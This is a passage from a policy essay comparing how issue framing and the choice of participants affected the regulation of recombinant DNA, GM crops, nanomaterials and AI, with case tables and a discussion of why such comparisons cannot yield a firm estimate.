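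In a 2014 *Milbank Quarterly* study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter followed nearly 1,400 members of these committees from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company that made the drug had a 63 percent chance of voting in its favor, compared with 52 percent for members without ties. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. So membership affected votes by around 11 percentage points in the worst case, but in Lurie's sample that was not enough to change a committee's advice. Neither study could measure the effect of choosing a whole committee of people with the same outlook.

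The EPA's limit on fine particles in the air comes closer to doing so. The Clean Air Act requires a limit that protects health with an adequate margin of safety, and a scientific committee advises on it. In 2018 the Trump administration disbanded the specialist panel that assisted the committee. By December 2019 the administration had chosen the committee's members, and that month most of them advised keeping the annual limit at 12 micrograms per cubic meter, which the EPA did.

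The Biden administration dismissed the members in 2021 and appointed a new committee, which agreed unanimously the next year that the limit was too weak. The EPA lowered it to 9 in 2024. The legal mandate stayed the same, so it can't explain the change. Newer studies may explain some of it, and each administration probably chose members likely to agree with it.

### Britain's GM debate of 2003

In GM Nation?, Britain's national debate on genetically modified crops, two kinds of people answered similar questions. The government paid for the debate, and an independent board ran it on a budget of £500,000. The board first held nine workshops where members of the public said what they wanted to discuss, so neither ministers nor seed companies chose the opening frame.

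Anyone could attend the main debate, which ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. It included an estimated 675 meetings, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. Of those who returned a form, 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 54 percent never wanted GM crops grown in the United Kingdom.

The board also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject, and met again. They began with milder and less certain views than the people who had sent in forms. By the second meeting they were more worried about the risks and less willing to see the crops grown soon, but also more open to possible benefits for medicine and poorer countries. The board concluded that the more people engaged with the subject, the more their concerns hardened.

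A team from Cardiff University, the University of East Anglia and the Institute of Food Research evaluated the debate independently. It criticized the short timetable, the small budget and the quality of the information participants received. The government's scientific review came out three days after the debate closed, so nobody at the meetings could use it. The evaluators also thought the board had overstated the strength of opposition in the wider public. In their own survey of 1,363 people that summer, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent neither supported nor opposed it.

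Who took part does not fully explain the difference between 86 percent and 36 percent, because the questions also differed and the people at the meetings had heard arguments. The difference is still far larger than any framing effect on attitudes to regulation in the survey experiments. A government would have found the public nearly unanimous if it relied on open meetings, but divided if it relied on a survey.

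Neither group determined the policy. In March 2004 the government rejected both a general ban and a general approval. Large field trials had found that growing herbicide-tolerant beet and oilseed rape harmed farmland wildlife, so ministers opposed those crops. They accepted one type of maize with conditions, but its maker, Bayer, withdrew it a few weeks later because the conditions made it unprofitable.

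### Citizens' panels on nanotechnology

In a citizens' jury, unlike an open meeting, the organizers choose the question and recruit ordinary people to answer it. Several such juries considered nanotechnology while governments were promoting it.

| Panel | Who organized it and who took part | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | Greenpeace, *The Guardian* and two universities; about 20 residents of West Yorkshire | Safety tests and plain labels for products with manufactured nanoparticles; public money for health and clean energy |
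| German consumer conference, 2006 | The federal institute that assesses risks to consumers; 16 citizens | Clear labels and definitions, and more research on risk before wider use |
| US National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | A research center with federal funding; 74 people in six places, on human enhancement | Treating illness ahead of enhancing healthy people; better public information and effective regulation |

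The panels' organizers ranged from an environmental group to a government agency, and they asked about different uses of the technology. Even so, no panel wanted to stop it, and all wanted more safeguards than existed. People who have time to study a technology may tend toward that position under either frame. However, the panels were very small, and their members had agreed to give up several days or evenings.

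No government had to adopt the recommendations. The EU later required labels for nanomaterials in cosmetics and, from the end of 2014, in food, as the German panel had wanted. But the European Parliament had been pressing for such rules for its own reasons, and nobody has shown that the panel affected the rules. The American forum was the kind of citizens' panel that the 2003 nanotechnology law called for, but no binding rule followed.

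The idea for France's compulsory register of nanomaterials came from environmental negotiations in 2007, at which unions, employers, environmental groups and local authorities had seats alongside the state. Parliament committed itself to the register in August 2009. France then held a national public debate on nanotechnology from October 2009 to February 2010, which protesters repeatedly disrupted. The register was introduced after the debate, but the debate does not explain the commitment to create it.

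### How frames choose participants, and participants choose frames

The way an issue is framed affects who thinks it concerns them. Schiff draws on two older ideas to explain this in AI policy. William Gormley, a political scientist, argued that when an issue is technical and gets little public attention, officials and the regulated industry settle it among themselves, which he called "board room politics". Theodore Lowi noted that people who are losing such an argument can try to redefine it as a question of who gains and who loses, which brings in others who had not thought the issue concerned them.

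Whether harm-first framing widens the debate depends partly on which harm a government puts first. At Asilomar the harm was an escaped microbe, and only specialists could estimate how likely that was. Britain's unions saw a workplace danger that concerned technicians and cleaners as well. Almost everyone can join a debate about whose job a machine will take, while a warning about the chemistry of nanoparticles draws in toxicologists.

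Governments also control access directly. In *Access Denied*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six American science agencies in the first six months of President Trump's second term, and found that the agencies had skipped the public comment period for 182 of them. The law allows this for some kinds of rule, so these omissions weren't necessarily violations.

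Participants can also choose the frame. Moss and Carpenter describe "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does and believe that helping it serves the public. No one has to bribe or threaten them. An official who has spent years discussing AI with its developers may write a strategy that opens with growth, and developers are then the obvious people to consult about the details.

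This loop makes it hard to know what to hold constant. If a frame determined who sat on a committee, comparing only governments with similar committees leaves out that part of the frame's effect, which was half or more of the total in the invented committee example at the start.

When nobody knows whether the frame or the committee came first, researchers can report a range, from the difference between governments with similar committees to the total difference. The true effect could still be smaller than either number, because something else, such as a new governing party, could have produced both the frame and the committee.

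### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases. Letters mark pairs of cases in which the frame and the participants did not change together. Pairs E and F each show the same body or rules before and after a change.

| Case | Opening frame | Who had a say | Government | Evidence of hazard | Resulting controls | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recombinant DNA, 1976 | Harm-first | Mostly scientists | Republican | Untested fears | Condition of federal grants | A, B |
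| British recombinant DNA, 1976–78 | Harm-first | Scientists, then also unions, industry and public members | Labour | The same | Stricter physical containment; later a duty to notify | A |
| US recombinant DNA, 1978–82 | Shifting to benefits | Scientists and more lay members | Democratic, then Republican | Lower estimated hazard | Much looser | B |
| US GM crops, 1986 | Benefit-first | Federal agencies; public comments | Republican | Few releases, no known harm | Existing laws | |
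| European GM crops, 1990 | Harm-first, with trade aims | National governments and Parliament | Mixed | The same | Consent before each release | |
| British nanomaterials, 2006–08 | Benefit-first | Ministries; 37 replies to a consultation | Labour | Laboratory studies, no accident | Voluntary reporting | C |
| French nanomaterials, 2013 | Benefit-first, but environmental talks proposed the rule | Unions, employers and environmental groups | Center-right, then Socialist | The same | Compulsory yearly reporting | C |
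| US nanomaterials, 2000–17 | Benefit-first | Agencies, firms and universities; panels without a vote | Both parties | The same | Voluntary, then one compulsory report | D |
| EU nanomaterials in cosmetics, 2009 | Benefit-first | Governments and an elected Parliament | Mixed | The same | Notice before sale; labels | D |
| British growth duty, 2017–25 | Growth added to protective duties | The same regulators | Conservative, then Labour | Varied by field | Few reported changes | E |
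| US agencies' own AI, 2024–25 | From managing risk to innovation | Many of the same officials | Democratic, then Republican | Little change | Most safeguards kept | F |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Leadership and benefits, then catastrophic risk | Legislature, lobbyists and governor | Democratic | Mostly forecasts | Vetoed | G |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Nearly the same | The same, plus academic advisers | Democratic | Somewhat stronger | Published plans and incident reports | G |
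| EU AI guidelines, 2019 | Benefit-first strategy | 52 appointed experts | 2014–19 Commission | Early cases of harm | Voluntary | H |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Growth strategy, risk-based law | Governments and Parliament | 2019–24 Commission | More cases, and ChatGPT | Bans, checks and fines | H |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Harm-first | 28 countries and the EU; few civil society groups | Conservative host | Mostly forecasts | Voluntary pledges | |
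| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Benefit-first | 90 countries and the EU; huge attendance | Hindu nationalist host | Stronger | Weaker voluntary pledges | |

The unmarked rows are the least informative. The American and European approaches to GM crops differed in both framing and participants, as did the first and latest AI summits, so neither comparison can separate the effect of framing from the effect of who took part.

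The rules on recombinant DNA give little support to the idea that including outsiders on committees makes rules strict. British unions gained their seats only after a working party with no union members had written the strict containment rules (A), and the American rules loosened just as lay members joined the committee (B). A shift in frame or a lower estimate of the hazard evidently had more effect than whatever the lay members wanted.

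Nanotechnology points the other way. Britain asked firms to report their nanomaterials and France required them to, though both had the same evidence about the hazard and were promoting the industry (C). The French rule came from talks in which unions and environmental groups could bargain. But those talks were about protecting the environment, so the framing differed as well as the participants. This is less of a problem in the transatlantic comparison (D), because the European and American strategies both stressed competitiveness. The European Parliament had a vote on cosmetics law and used it, while the American panels could only make suggestions. Differences in chemicals law explain some of the gap in regulation.

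Two of the pairs come closest to isolating the effect of the frame. British regulators kept their jobs and protective duties when they gained a duty to consider growth (E), and about five of 56 said the new duty had changed a decision. Many of the American officials who ran their agencies' AI programs stayed when the White House put innovation first (F), and most of the safeguards stayed too. Both pairs suggest that a new frame has a small effect when people and statutes stay in place. But the British regulators were describing their own behavior, and the American change in frame came with a change of party in the White House.

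In California the framing barely changed, and adding expert advisers did not preserve the audits they supported (G). The governor's veto had more effect. In Europe, voluntary guidelines from appointed experts gave way to a law with outright bans once Parliament had a vote (H), though the Commission and, in part, the framing had also changed. Across these cases, having a vote or a veto seems to matter more than having an advisory role.

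### Why the table can't give a number

The table is too small to give a meaningful estimate of how many points a benefit-first frame takes off a score for the controls. Even if each of the five explanatory columns, including place, had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has only 17 rows. Many different mixtures of causes would fit those rows equally well.

The 17 rows aren't independent either, so they contain less information than 17 separate experiments would. Britain applied European law, American and European biologists cited each other's rules, and SB 53 is a revised version of SB 1047.

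The cases are also not a random sample. Technologies enter histories like this one because people argued about them or because a rule was unusually strict or late. If governments often promote a technology for growth and then regulate it adequately without controversy, those cases are missing. Anyone choosing pairs afterwards also knows how each one ended. If each pair were a coin toss, the chance of all six pointing the expected way would be 1 in 64, but that calculation fails if the author picked the six from a larger set because they showed a clear contrast.

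A better study would start by listing every new technology that a set of governments launched over some period, before looking at what happened to the rules. Coders who had not seen the rules would classify the framing of the opening documents, and others would record the participants and the controls separately. Without such a study, the pairs can show which explanations fail in particular cases, but not how much a frame usually matters.
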